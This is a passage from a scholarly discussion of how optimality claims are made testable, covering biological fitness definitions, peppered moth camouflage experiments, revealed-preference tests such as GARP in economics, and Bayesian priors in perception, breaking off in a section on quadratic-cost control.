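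The fitness of a trait is easier to study than the fitness of an individual because many organisms share the trait. If someone tosses 1,000 coins once each, the proportion of heads estimates their average bias with a standard deviation of at most 0.016, even if every coin has a different bias. Similarly, we can learn a good deal about the fitness of dark wings from the lives of 1,000 dark moths. Sober still agrees that fitness is not the same as actual reproductive success. Pence and Ramsey, by contrast, treat individual fitness as fundamental, since the fitness of a trait is either an average of individual fitnesses or depends partly on them.

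### Why expected offspring is not enough

Brandon originally measured an individual's fitness by its expected, or average, number of offspring, but that average can rank organisms wrongly. In a later example, Brandon compared a type that leaves two offspring in every generation with a type that alternates between one and three. The table adds two more types. Each type is assumed to start with one organism, and parents to die after breeding.

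| Offspring in alternate generations | Average | Descendants after ten generations | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 243 | 1.73 |
| 1 and 3.5 | 2.25 | 525 | 1.87 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 1,024 | 2 |

Offspring multiply from one generation to the next, so a bad generation reduces every later one. Over two generations, the steady type multiplies its numbers by 2 × 2 = 4, while the type that alternates between one and three multiplies them by 1 × 3 = 3. The growth factor in the last column is the geometric mean, which here is the square root of the two numbers' product. The type that alternates between 1 and 3.5 has a higher average than the steady type but ends up with about half as many descendants.

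Brandon responded in 1990 by subtracting a correction from the average:

A* = Σ P(Q) × Q − f(E, σ²),

where Q is a possible number of offspring, P(Q) is its probability, and f is "some function" of the environment E and the variance σ². To reproduce the growth factors in the table, f would have to be 0.27 for the type that alternates between one and three, and 0.5 for the type that alternates between one and four. Brandon says that nobody can specify the form of f before knowing the details of the case. This is harmless if a biologist works it out from the pattern of good and bad years and then predicts 243 descendants. If she chooses f after counting the 243, she has an adjustable term much like the precision that free-energy theorists assign to a hunger striker's expectations.

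Besides correcting for variance, Brandon would need separate corrections for the sterility of offspring and the timing of reproduction. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves their number of offspring unchanged but makes all those offspring sterile. If one organism has two offspring at the age of five and another has two at the age of ten, and their descendants do the same, the early breeder has four living descendants after ten years and the late breeder has two.

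Pence and Ramsey argue that such cases refute the formula and not the idea that fitness is a propensity. They start again from all the lines of descent that an organism might found, each with its probability. If φ(t) is the size of a line at time t, then

F = exp[lim (1/t) × average of ln φ(t)],

where the average runs over the possible lines, weighted by their probabilities, and the limit is taken as t grows without bound. The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition, dividing by t gives a rate, and the exponential converts that rate back into a growth factor. For the steady type, φ(t) is 2 to the power t, so F is 2. For the type that alternates between one and three, F is 1.73. Because t measures time and not generations, the formula also favors the early breeder, whose line grows by a factor of 1.15 a year, compared with 1.07 for the late one.

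Another of their examples compares an organism that always leaves one offspring with one that is equally likely to leave none or two. Both have an expected number of one, and the expected size of each line stays at one forever. But if the second organism's descendants each face the same odds independently, its line has an 86 percent chance of dying out within ten generations and is practically certain to die out eventually. The organism that always leaves one is therefore fitter.

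Extinction is also a problem for the new formula. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula, taken literally, makes F zero whenever there is any chance of extinction, and every real organism runs that risk. Pence and Ramsey therefore assume that some chance of survival always remains, and suggest, for instance, counting a line as extinct once it falls below a small threshold. They admit that the assumption is biologically unrealistic, though common in mathematical demography. Their formula also requires that population dynamics are not chaotic and that selection doesn't depend on how crowded the population is. They cite more advanced mathematical work that relaxes these two requirements.

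Within those limits, the definition contains no correction that a biologist could choose after seeing the result. It is close to quantities that biologists already estimate. For example, Cohen and Heyde used the equivalent measure for whole populations to study striped bass in the Potomac River and got an accurate average growth rate. But F is still a rate at which descendants accumulate. "The fitter probably leave more descendants in the long run" follows from this definition even more directly than it did from Brandon's, so Waters's objection stands despite the better mathematics.

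### Predicting which moths survive

Claims about particular traits are different, because biologists can often measure a trait before they know which organisms survive. The peppered moth has a pale, speckled form and a dark one. Dark moths spread during the Industrial Revolution, when pollution killed the lichen on trees and covered the bark in soot. Pale moths recovered after Britain's clean air laws of the 1950s. Biologists had long attributed both changes to birds, which eat the moths they can see. But nobody had objectively measured how well the moths were hidden, according to *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value of peppered moth camouflage* (Walton and Stevens, 2018). Earlier researchers had relied on human vision, but birds can also see ultraviolet light.

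Walton and Stevens photographed 65 pale and 65 dark museum specimens of moths in visible and ultraviolet light. They also photographed bark from 130 trees, half of it covered in lichen and half plain. They then used a model of bird vision to score how much each moth differed from its background. A score near 1 means a bird could barely tell the moth from the bark, and higher scores mean worse camouflage.

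| Average difference from background | Pale moths | Dark moths |
|---|---|---|
| Lichen, color | 2.99 | 8.03 |
| Lichen, lightness | 1.82 | 6.64 |
| Plain bark, color | 9.81 | 8.95 |
| Plain bark, lightness | 8.56 | 3.07 |

On lichen, the pale moths matched better in both color and lightness. On plain bark, the dark moths matched better in lightness, and the small difference in color was not statistically significant. Walton and Stevens predicted from these results that pale moths would survive better in unpolluted woodland.

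To test this, they made 500 artificial moths with edible pastry bodies and paper wings printed to match either the pale or the dark form. They pinned them to lichen-covered trunks in ten blocks, mostly in Cornwall, and recorded which ones birds attacked over 48 hours. The estimated probability of surviving the full 48 hours was 0.64 for the pale targets and 0.43 for the dark ones. The number of targets that were taken by other animals or disappeared was similar for both forms, at 20 pale and 17 dark.

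The two forms would have survived equally often if birds had searched by shape or noticed the pastry regardless of the wings. Paper moths don't reproduce, so the experiment measured only two days of survival, which is one component of fitness. The dark targets' bodies also matched their wings less well in color than the pale targets' bodies did. Walton and Stevens think this mattered little, since the wings were about seven times larger in area and the bodies matched well in lightness. Testing the same targets on plain bark would help to rule out the color mismatch as the cause. Judging by the camouflage scores, the dark targets should lose their disadvantage there and perhaps do better, whereas a badly matched body should remain a handicap.

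Evidence from living animals supports the same conclusion. *Camouflage predicts survival in ground-nesting birds* (Troscianko, Wilson-Aggarwal and colleagues, 2016) measured camouflage as the birds' main predators would see it. Plovers and coursers run from an approaching threat and leave their eggs exposed, and their clutches survived more often when the contrast of the eggs matched the ground. Nightjars stay on the nest, and their clutches survived more often when the pattern of the adult's plumage matched its surroundings. Survival depended on the camouflage of whichever a predator would see, the eggs or the adult, and a biologist could have worked out which from the parents' behavior.

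### What free energy and utility would need

The explanation of moth survival isn't circular, because researchers scored camouflage from photographs and measured survival on tree trunks. It also concerns pale wings on lichen, not fitness in general. If the dark targets had survived better, the result would have counted against the claim that camouflage makes pale moths fitter in those woods. It would not have counted against "the fittest survive", because biologists could have concluded that the dark moths were fitter for some other reason. Robert Peters, an ecologist who pressed the charge of tautology in the 1970s, granted that a specific theory can make predictions if it defines fitness independently, for example as the capacity to burrow, but added that its failure could never affect the general statement. He was right about the general statement, but biologists don't need it to be testable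 if they can test the specific claims.

"Survival of the fittest" is no more refutable than the free energy principle, so Hohwy's contrast between the principle and natural selection, which evidence could have refuted, is less sharp than it sounds. Biologists are better off mainly because they have many measurements like the camouflage scores. The nearest equivalent in active inference would be a preference distribution that a scientist estimates without using the behavior it should explain. The dark-room dispute showed that making such an estimate is easy for body temperature but much harder for an expectation of seeing friends.

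Utility is also harder to measure than fitness. Biologists with different theories about wing camouflage can still agree to count survivors and offspring, but an economist can't count how much utility a shopper got from a purchase or check whether another purchase would have given her more. The shopper's choices are the only outcome to observe, and they are often also the evidence for her tastes. Using some of her choices to predict others, as in the umbrella example, keeps the evidence separate from the test, but only if her tastes stay the same in between.

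## How economists made utility maximization testable

Economists can test whether a shopper maximizes utility without knowing what she likes. They compare her purchases and check whether a single set of tastes could explain them all. This method, called revealed preference, dates to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. It requires a fixed list of goods, a record of prices and quantities on each shopping trip, and the assumption that more is better. If she maximizes utility, each purchase shows that she likes what she bought at least as much as anything else she could have afforded.

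### Two baskets of rice and beans

In the first week, rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2. In the second week, the prices are reversed. The table gives the cost of two baskets in each week and marks the one the shopper bought.

| | 1 kilo of rice, 2 of beans | 2 kilos of rice, 1 of beans |
|---|---|---|
| First week's prices | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Second week's prices | 4 | 5 (bought) |

In the first week she could have bought the basket with 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, and spent the remaining 1 on another third of a kilo of each. If more is better, this larger basket has a higher utility than the rice basket alone. She chose the basket with more beans instead, so if she maximizes utility, the beans basket must have a higher utility than the rice basket. By the same reasoning, her purchase in the second week implies the opposite, so no utility function for which more is better can fit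 both purchases.

If she had swapped the weeks of the two purchases, each basket would have cost 4 when she bought it, and she could not have afforded the other, which would have cost 5. Many utility functions fit those purchases. One multiplies the kilos of rice by the kilos of beans. With 4 to spend at the first week's prices, the largest possible product is 2, which she gets by buying 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans.

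The test depends on the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without it a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases, just as a constant reward makes every sequence of twitches optimal. The assumption also excludes the indicator utility, which gives 1 to the basket a shopper bought and 0 to a basket with more of everything. Utility may depend only on what is in the basket, so a theorist can't give the shopper one function for the first week and another for the second.

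Sometimes an inconsistency appears only across three or more purchases. Suppose a man buys a kilo of rice when rice costs 2, beans 1 and lentils 3. Later he buys a kilo of beans when beans cost 2, lentils 1 and rice 3, and then a kilo of lentils when lentils cost 2, rice 1 and beans 3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they imply that he prefers rice to beans, beans to lentils, and lentils to rice.

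On trip t, a shopper faces prices pₜ and buys basket xₜ. At those prices, the basket she bought on trip s would have cost pₜ·xₛ. She reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, and a strict preference if the inequality is strict. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out chains of baskets, of any length, in which she reveals a preference for each basket over the next and a strict preference for the last over the first.

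Anyone who maximizes an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, since otherwise some basket would have a higher utility than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous and increasing utility function fits all of them. The proof looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each trip, such that for every pair of trips

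uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

In the table, the basket she didn't buy always costs 1 less than the one she did. The inequalities are therefore u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible for positive numbers. If she had bought the baskets in the opposite weeks, the other basket would always have cost 1 more, and setting both utility levels to 0 and both λs to 1 would work. The proof then builds the utility function

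U(x) = the smallest, over all trips t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

In this example, the utility function is the cost of a basket at whichever week's prices make it cheaper, minus 4. No basket she could afford with 4 has a utility above 0, and the baskets she bought have a utility of exactly 0. The product of the quantities of rice and beans also fits her choices, so passing the test doesn't reveal which utility function she has.

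The claim that a shopper maximizes some increasing function of a fixed list of goods is far narrower than Boland's irrefutable claim that everyone maximizes something. No shopper maximizing such a function would make both purchases in the table, so two shopping trips can be enough to refute the narrower claim.

Adding assumptions doesn't always make a claim more testable. Economists often assume that utility is concave, which means that a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Afriat's function is already concave, so any purchases that refute concavity also refute utility maximization, as *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) notes. Another common assumption, that people at fixed prices increase all their purchases in proportion to their income, does rule out some purchases that satisfy GARP.

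### When passing means little

Suppose prices stay the same while a shopper has a budget of 4 one week and 8 the next, and she always spends everything. She couldn't have afforded the second week's purchase in the first week, so her choice that week can't show that she prefers the smaller purchase to the larger one. She therefore passes GARP whatever she buys. Echenique, Lee and Shum warn that GARP is a weak test whenever spending varies a lot relative to prices. Prices change often in the supermarket records they use, which is one advantage of those data.

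The test can also be weak when the budgets cross. Suppose the shopper has 5 to spend at each week's prices for rice and beans. She fails only if she buys less than 1⅔ kilos of rice in the first week, when rice is cheap, and less than 1⅔ kilos of beans in the second, when beans are cheap. A shopper with no tastes, who picked a random point on each budget line, would do each of these with probability one third and both with probability one ninth, and so would pass 89 percent of the time.

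Stephen Bronars made this calculation a standard check in 1987. A researcher simulates shoppers who choose at random from the budgets that real people faced. The share of simulated shoppers who violate GARP is the power of the test, which is 0.11 in the rice and beans example.

Crawford and De Rock trace the random shopper to Gary Becker, who asked in 1962 how much of economics would still hold if people chose irrationally. Much of it would, because budgets restrict everyone. Shoppers who choose at random buy, on average, the basket at the midpoint of the budget line. With 4 to spend, that is 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans in the first week, and 1 of rice and 2 of beans in the second. When rice becomes more expensive, they buy less of it on average, although only the limits of their budgets have affected their choices. These averages are also exactly what a person maximizing rice times beans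 would buy, so an economist who saw only the averages would find a perfect fit to a utility function that none of the shoppers has.

The power of a test depends on how random choice is defined. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, object that spreading choices evenly along the budget line is arbitrary, since shoppers who chose at random might favor some parts of it. They propose taking the proportions in which a person bought the goods and shuffling them among her budgets. If she ignored prices, her actual record should be no more consistent than the shuffled ones.

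Random choice is the default in this test, so a person counts as a maximizer only if the evidence for it is strong. Two purchases are too few, because they have only two possible arrangements, and under random choice the actual one has a one-in-two chance of being the more consistent. With three purchases there are six arrangements, and the chance that the actual one is the most consistent is still one in six. At least four purchases, which have 24 arrangements, are needed to bring that chance below the customary 5 percent.

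### Subtracting the easy passes

When people satisfy GARP, it may be a triumph for economics or a sign that "almost anything goes", according to Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* To separate the two, they adopt a score that the game theorist Reinhard Selten had proposed in 1991:

predictive success = r − a,

where r is the proportion of people who pass and a is the proportion of possible behavior that would pass. The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when nearly everyone passes a test that random choosers nearly always fail, and 0 when people do no better than random choosers.

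For example, suppose shoppers bought 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans in the first week, and 1 of rice and 2 of beans in the second. In the third week both goods cost 1 per kilo and each shopper has 3 to spend. They can buy anywhere from 0 to 3 kilos of rice, but only amounts from 1 to 2 kilos are consistent with their earlier purchases. A shopper who now buys 2.5 kilos of rice and half a kilo of beans is inconsistent, because that basket cost 3.5 in the first week and she instead paid 4 for one she could still afford now. The consistent amounts make up a third of the budget line, so if 60 percent of the shoppers choose one of them, predictive success is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27.

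Beatty and Crawford applied the score to a large panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it could radically change economists' view of how well their theory performs. *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck 2015) gives figures for 671 Spanish households that bought tobacco in each of eight consecutive quarters. The table compares four theories of their spending on 14 kinds of goods. The percentages follow from Demuynck's results, which include both the ratio r/a and the difference.

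| Theory | Households that pass | Random choosers that pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some stable, increasing utility function (GARP) | 92% | 91% | 0.012 |
| Life cycle: the same utility function every quarter, with the future discounted at a constant rate | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Life cycle, with utility also depending on last quarter's smoking | 26% | 23% | 0.033 |
| Life cycle, with utility also depending on a habit built up by all past smoking | 53% | 38% | 0.151 |

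GARP has by far the highest pass rate, but its score is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.008 to 0.033) because almost any choices these households could have made would have passed. The plain life-cycle theory also scores about zero, but because it rules out nearly all possible choices, including those of every household but one. The theory with a built-up smoking habit fits barely half the households, yet it is the only one of the four whose score is clearly above zero.

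The finding that 92 percent of households behave as if they maximize utility thus provides almost no evidence that they actually do, even though the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is refutable.

### Budgets that leave room to fail

Experimenters can choose budget lines that cross often. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) had 1,182 Dutch adults make 25 decisions each. In each decision, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a place on a budget line. The slope of the line set how many red points the participant gave up for each extra blue one, and it changed from one decision to the next. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the experimenters paid each person for one randomly chosen decision, at 25 cents a point.

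Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers facing 25 budgets each, and all of them violated GARP. Among the real participants, 269, or 22.8 percent, had no violations. Since essentially no random chooser passes with this many budgets, GARP's predictive success is about 0.23. That is far better than its 0.012 for the Spanish households, even though a much larger proportion of the households passed.

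It also means that more than three quarters of the participants did not exactly maximize any increasing utility function of the two accounts. To measure how close they came, Choi and colleagues used Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, one multiplies every budget by the same fraction before working out what the person could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction that leaves no violations of GARP. The shopper who paid 5 for each basket when the other cost 4 has an index of 4/5, or 0.8. Someone who satisfies GARP has an index of 1.

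The participants averaged 0.881, while the random choosers averaged 0.659. More than half the participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 percent of the random choosers. Choi and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the consistency of the person managing their finances. This correlation doesn't show that consistency makes people richer, but it suggests that the experiment measured something that lasts beyond its 25 rounds. Researchers have since given language models similar tests.

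The claim that someone approximately maximizes utility is looser than GARP, so economists have to choose how much deviation to allow. Varian suggested counting people as maximizers if their index is at least 0.95, and 45.2 percent of the Dutch participants were above that threshold. According to Cherchye and colleagues, he admitted choosing the number mainly for sentimental reasons, and other economists use 0.90 or 0.99. An economist who picked the threshold after seeing the scores could classify almost any proportion of people as rational. Echenique (2021) adds in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* that the index can rank people wrongly, because someone with less stable preferences can get the higher score.

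Consistent choices can also be very poor ones. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people put all or nearly all their points in the same account almost every time. Always choosing the blue account, for example, maximizes a utility function that counts only blue points, so it satisfies GARP perfectly. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so anyone who chose blue when blue points were more expensive could have had more points at the same odds by choosing red.

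Choi and colleagues devised a stricter test to detect such choices. They combined each person's 25 decisions with a copy of those decisions in which the colors were swapped. Someone who ignores color should be as consistent across all 50 as across the original 25. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The additional failures come entirely from the assumption that color shouldn't matter, which is not part of GARP.

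### An apple after refusing a pear

All these tests rely on a list of what people choose between, and any contradiction can be explained away by something missing from the list. Suppose the shopper with the contradictory baskets also bought an unrecorded coffee in the second week. If coffee cost 2 in the first week, her complete second basket would have cost 4 + 2 = 6 at first-week prices. She spent only 5 that week, which wasn't enough to buy that basket, so she never turned it down and the contradiction disappears. Crawford and De Rock cite a proof by Varian that if all the prices or all the quantities of even one good are missing, some values for them will always make the purchases consistent with utility maximization.

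A theorist can also do this without a missing good, by dividing the recorded goods more finely. Someone chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. If "an apple after refusing a pear" is a different option from "an apple after refusing a plum", there are six options instead of three, and each occurs in only one choice, so the choices can't form a cycle. Under the ordinary description, three fruits allow eight patterns of choice between pairs, six of them consistent. Five fruits allow 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 are consistent, so the test becomes demanding. Under the finer description, every pattern is consistent, however many fruits there are.

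The philosophers John Broome and James Dreier both saw this as a problem for the idea that rationality means having consistent preferences. In Broome's example, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, yet they make sense. A defender of consistency can reply that staying home instead of visiting Rome is a different outcome from staying home instead of mountaineering. Maurice then ranks the first of these highest and the second lowest, with Rome and mountaineering in between. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes this as a common way to rescue the requirements of decision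 theory from counterexamples, and cites Broome's warning that it can make those requirements vacuous.

Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is a reason to care which trip Maurice turned down, so his two ways of staying home may count as different outcomes. Having refused a pear is ordinarily no reason to value an apple more or less, so the fruit-chooser is still inconsistent. Broome thinks this remedy conflicts with what he calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, because it rules out some preferences for their content even when they are coherent.

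Dreier was drawn to the Humean view, and Humeans can answer that the differences that count are those the person cares about. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends moderate Humeanism this way. Decision theory assumes that the description of a problem contains everything that matters to the agent, so it cannot determine whether a given description is legitimate. That protects the Humean from Broome's argument, but it also lets someone defend the fruit-chooser by saying that refused pears matter to her.

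Broome's rule has an advantage for predicting behavior, because an observer can apply it without looking at the choices in question. Its weakness is that people do care about things they have no reason to care about. If a man dislikes apples after refusing pears, a psychologist should use that fact to predict what he will eat, even if he has no reason for the dislike. The Humean rule allows for this, but it needs evidence about what he cares about, and choices can't provide it directly. Maurice will never have to choose between turning down Rome to stay home and turning down a mountain trip to stay home, because the two can't be options in the same choice.

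Indirect evidence is still available. If Maurice is worried that others will think him a coward, he should be content to stay home when a doctor has forbidden him to climb, or when nobody will learn of the invitation. If he goes mountaineering anyway, that explanation is wrong. The claim that he just values staying home less when the alternative is mountaineering yields no such predictions.

People's plans and regrets can also count as evidence. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper imagines Sylvester, who decides that being a rich dentist would make him happier than being a poet, then neglects his practice to write poems. If we say that he is still maximizing utility because his priorities must have changed, and we would say the same whatever he did, then his priorities place no constraint on his behavior. Yet Sylvester still regrets the money he won't make and the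 cavities he won't fill, and Piper takes such a case to show that he is acting against priorities he still holds.

Beatty and Crawford's score lets economists compare descriptions without deciding which are reasonable or knowing what anyone was thinking. The smoking-habit theory in Demuynck's table also uses a finer description, because it treats a cigarette after years of smoking as a different good from a cigarette after abstaining. Compared with the plain life-cycle theory, it raised the proportion of random choosers who pass from almost none to 38 percent, but it raised the proportion of households who pass by more, to 53 percent. If Demuynck had described every purchase by everything the household had bought before, all the households and all the random choosers would have passed, and the score would have been zero. If an economist tries hundreds of descriptions and reports the one with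 the best score, it might have won by luck, so the economist would have to test it on households whose data weren't used to choose it.

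## Whether priors, costs and simplicity can be fixed in advance

Economists could test utility maximization because they fixed part of the utility function, namely the list of goods and the assumption that more is better, before observing any purchases. A theorist who wants to make a stronger claim has to fix more in advance. She can measure the free terms in a separate experiment, allow only a narrow family of them, or accept only the simplest ones that fit. Critics doubt that theorists do this often enough, while defenders cite cases where they have.

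### Measuring a prior

Suppose a woman has to point at a faint light somewhere to the left or right of a mark on a wall. Her eyes give her a noisy reading of its position. If the lights' positions follow a bell curve centered on the mark, and the noise follows a bell curve too, the estimate with the smallest average squared error multiplies the reading by

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

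On average, she points 80 percent of the way from the mark to the light. If the noise variance is 1, her prior variance must be 4, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. This doesn't test the model by itself, since some prior variance fits any percentage between 0 and 100. But if the experimenter dims the light until the noise variance is 4, the same prior implies that she will point only 50 percent of the way, because 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

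If she goes 60 percent of the way, a theorist could still call her optimal by supposing that her prior variance has risen to 6 or that the noise variance is 2.67. The experimenter can rule out the lower noise by measuring it separately, from how often she misjudges which of two nearby lights is further left, but needs evidence other than her pointing to rule out the wider prior.

In 2011, the vision scientists Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli obtained both kinds of evidence for the perceived orientation of lines. Five people looked at two arrays of small striped patches and judged whether the right-hand array was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise relative to the left-hand one. The patches in some arrays all had the same orientation, while in others their orientations varied with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees, which made the average harder to judge. The team used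 comparisons between arrays of the same kind to measure how noisy people's judgments were. Comparisons between a uniform and a varied array showed a bias of up to 12 degrees, with the varied array looking closer to horizontal or vertical, whichever was nearer. The prior that the team inferred from these judgments had peaks at horizontal and vertical.

They then measured the orientations of edges in a large collection of photographs of natural scenes. Horizontal and vertical edges were the most common there too. With this measured distribution as its prior and no adjustable numbers, the model predicted the pooled choices better than it did with the prior inferred from those choices, which had six adjustable numbers. It even did better than curves with 24 adjustable numbers fitted directly to the data. With a prior that made all orientations equally likely, the model predicted either no bias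 or a small one in the wrong direction.

The team still had a choice of photographs. People's priors matched natural scenes better than human-made or mixed ones, and the team suggested that the priors may have adapted over very long periods. If city streets had matched better, the team could have suggested that people learn the prior from the places where they live. Experiments that change what an animal sees can limit this freedom. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* describes kittens that grew up seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. They became behaviorally blind to lines in the other direction, and the bias persisted through years of normal sight. A theorist therefore can't treat a cat's prior simply as a record of its current surroundings.

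Researchers can also look for the prior in the brain. If the visual system represents common orientations more precisely than rare ones, its precision should follow the distribution of orientations in photographs. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports a rough match in both people's judgments and the early visual cortex.

### Predicting bias without the prior

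Wei and Stocker (2017), in *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability*, derived a prediction that doesn't require anyone to know the prior. They assume that the brain represents the most common stimuli most precisely. The discrimination threshold D, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, is then inversely proportional to the stimulus's probability p. They also show that if the noise is small and comes mainly from the observer's own nervous system, a Bayesian observer's bias is proportional to the slope of 1/p². Since 1/p is proportional to D, the prior drops out:

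bias ∝ slope of D².

For example, people's thresholds for many quantities are a fixed percentage of the quantity. If the threshold D for a weight w is 0.02w, then D² is 0.0004w² and its slope is 0.0008w, so the bias should double when the weight doubles. For orientation, the threshold is lowest at horizontal and vertical and highest halfway between them. The slope of D² is zero at all these points, so the bias should be zero there and largest somewhere in between. A bias that peaked at 45 degrees would contradict the prediction.

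Wei and Stocker compared the formula with published measurements of perceived orientation, direction of motion, heading, visual frequency and speed, and found the predicted patterns. The formula also fitted changes in bias and threshold caused by surrounding patterns or previous stimuli, although some of these data were sparse.

The formula fixes the shape of the bias but not its size or sign. The bias in perceived speed has the opposite sign from the biases in the other quantities. Wei and Stocker suggest that people judging speed care more about being exactly right, perhaps to catch a moving object, than about keeping their average error small. This explanation would be ad hoc if the sign were the only evidence for it. An experimenter could test it by paying some people only for nearly exact answers and paying others more for smaller squared errors, then checking whether the two groups'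 biases differ in sign.

The sign of the orientation bias raises a similar worry. According to the formula, a line tilted slightly from vertical should look more tilted than it is, but the varied patches in the 2011 experiment looked less tilted. Wei and Stocker don't expect their formula to hold when most of the uncertainty comes from the stimulus, as it did in those arrays. Experimenters decide how much the patches vary, so they know in advance whether this exception applies, which makes it harder to invoke only when the formula fails.

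Even a successful prediction may not show which quantity the brain optimizes. In *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, Morais and Pillow proved that the same relation follows from a much larger family of neural codes than the one Wei and Stocker assumed. The measurements therefore support the relation more strongly than they support the claim that the brain maximizes the information it carries about stimuli.

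Measuring a prior from the world would help to separate these claims. *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* proposes a test of this kind for illusions in which an object's size or material affects how heavy it feels. Some objects feel equally heavy whether or not people can tell their size and material. The theory implies that such an object has the most probable weight for something that looks like it. Researchers could check this by weighing many ordinary objects.

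### Just-so stories

The orientation studies leave much less room for convenient choices than some other Bayesian work. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that theorists can adjust priors, likelihoods and utility functions until almost any behavior looks close to optimal. One example is the illusion that objects move more slowly when contrast is low. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained it by a prior that favors slow speeds, which has more influence at low contrast because the evidence from the eyes is weaker. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior.

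Later experiments found that fast objects often look *faster* at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that if their own data showed this effect, a prior that rises at high speeds would fit the data. Either prior is hard to check. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review, explains that photographs aren't enough to measure the speed of images across the retina, because that speed depends on how the eyes, head and body move. It also describes an indirect test. When people move forward, images at the edge of their vision mostly stream outward, so a prior learned from experience should favor outward motion there instead of slow motion. The review describes the results as strong evidence that priors match the environment.

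Utility functions can be just as flexible. Soccer goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they usually jump early. A 2009 study argued that this is still optimal, because goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after jumping. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, that would have been called optimal too, because it minimizes goals. A psychologist could make the explanation testable by asking goalkeepers beforehand how bad each outcome would feel. If the explanation is right, those who would feel no worse about conceding after standing still should jump early less often.

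Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bayesian models can be refuted, although the general framework can't. They deny that their models are more flexible than others. Network models of reading, for example, often set a word's resting activity in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, simply because this fits the data. They also say that researchers rarely aim to show that people are optimal, but agree that doing so requires strong constraints. In a 2006 study of everyday predictions, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum collected the actual distributions of the quantities people were predicting and derived the model's answers from them.

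In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) object that when one set of priors and likelihoods fits the data, another would probably fit just as well. They say they never claimed that Bayesian models had more free parameters than their rivals. Their objection is a fair criticism of the speed model, in which the illusion was the main evidence for the prior. It is much weaker against the 2011 orientation study, because nobody adjusted the photographs to fit the observers.

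Griffiths and colleagues mention another way to estimate priors, in which one person reproduces a stimulus from memory, a second reproduces the first person's version, and so on. If they are all Bayesian and share a prior, the distribution of their reproductions should approach that prior. In the pointing example, each person keeps 80 percent of the distance from the mark, so a light that starts 10 units away will be, on average, about 1 unit away after ten people. If people answer with a random draw from their updated beliefs, as many Bayesian models assume, the variance of the answers settles at 4, the variance of the prior. If they report the average of those beliefs instead, it settles at 1.78. A researcher who is wrong about how people choose their answers will therefore get the prior wrong.

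Researchers can also use Bayesian models without claiming that behavior is optimal. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) reviewed eight kinds of perceptual decision in which people fall short of the best performance, such as by setting poor criteria for choosing between answers or trading speed against accuracy badly. Rahnev and Denison advise researchers to stop asking whether behavior is optimal and to build detailed models that explain it across many tasks. A prior estimated in one task then has to fit behavior in the next, which limits the theorist's choice of prior even if nobody has measured it in the environment.

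### Controllers that no quadratic cost makes optimal

A theorist who can't measure a cost can still restrict its form. In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which controllers minimize a quadratic cost. A simplified broom balanced on someone's hand shows how much such a restriction can exclude. Let x be how far the broom leans and u the correction applied to it, with

dx/dt = x + u.

Without correction, the broom falls faster the further it leans. A controller that sets u = −kx changes the equation to dx/dt = −(k − 1)x, so it brings the broom upright whenever k is above 1. Suppose the cost at each moment is qx² + ru², where q is the price of leaning and can't be negative, and r is the price of effort and must be positive. Starting from a lean of 1, x shrinks as exp(−(k − 1)t). Adding up the cost over all future time gives

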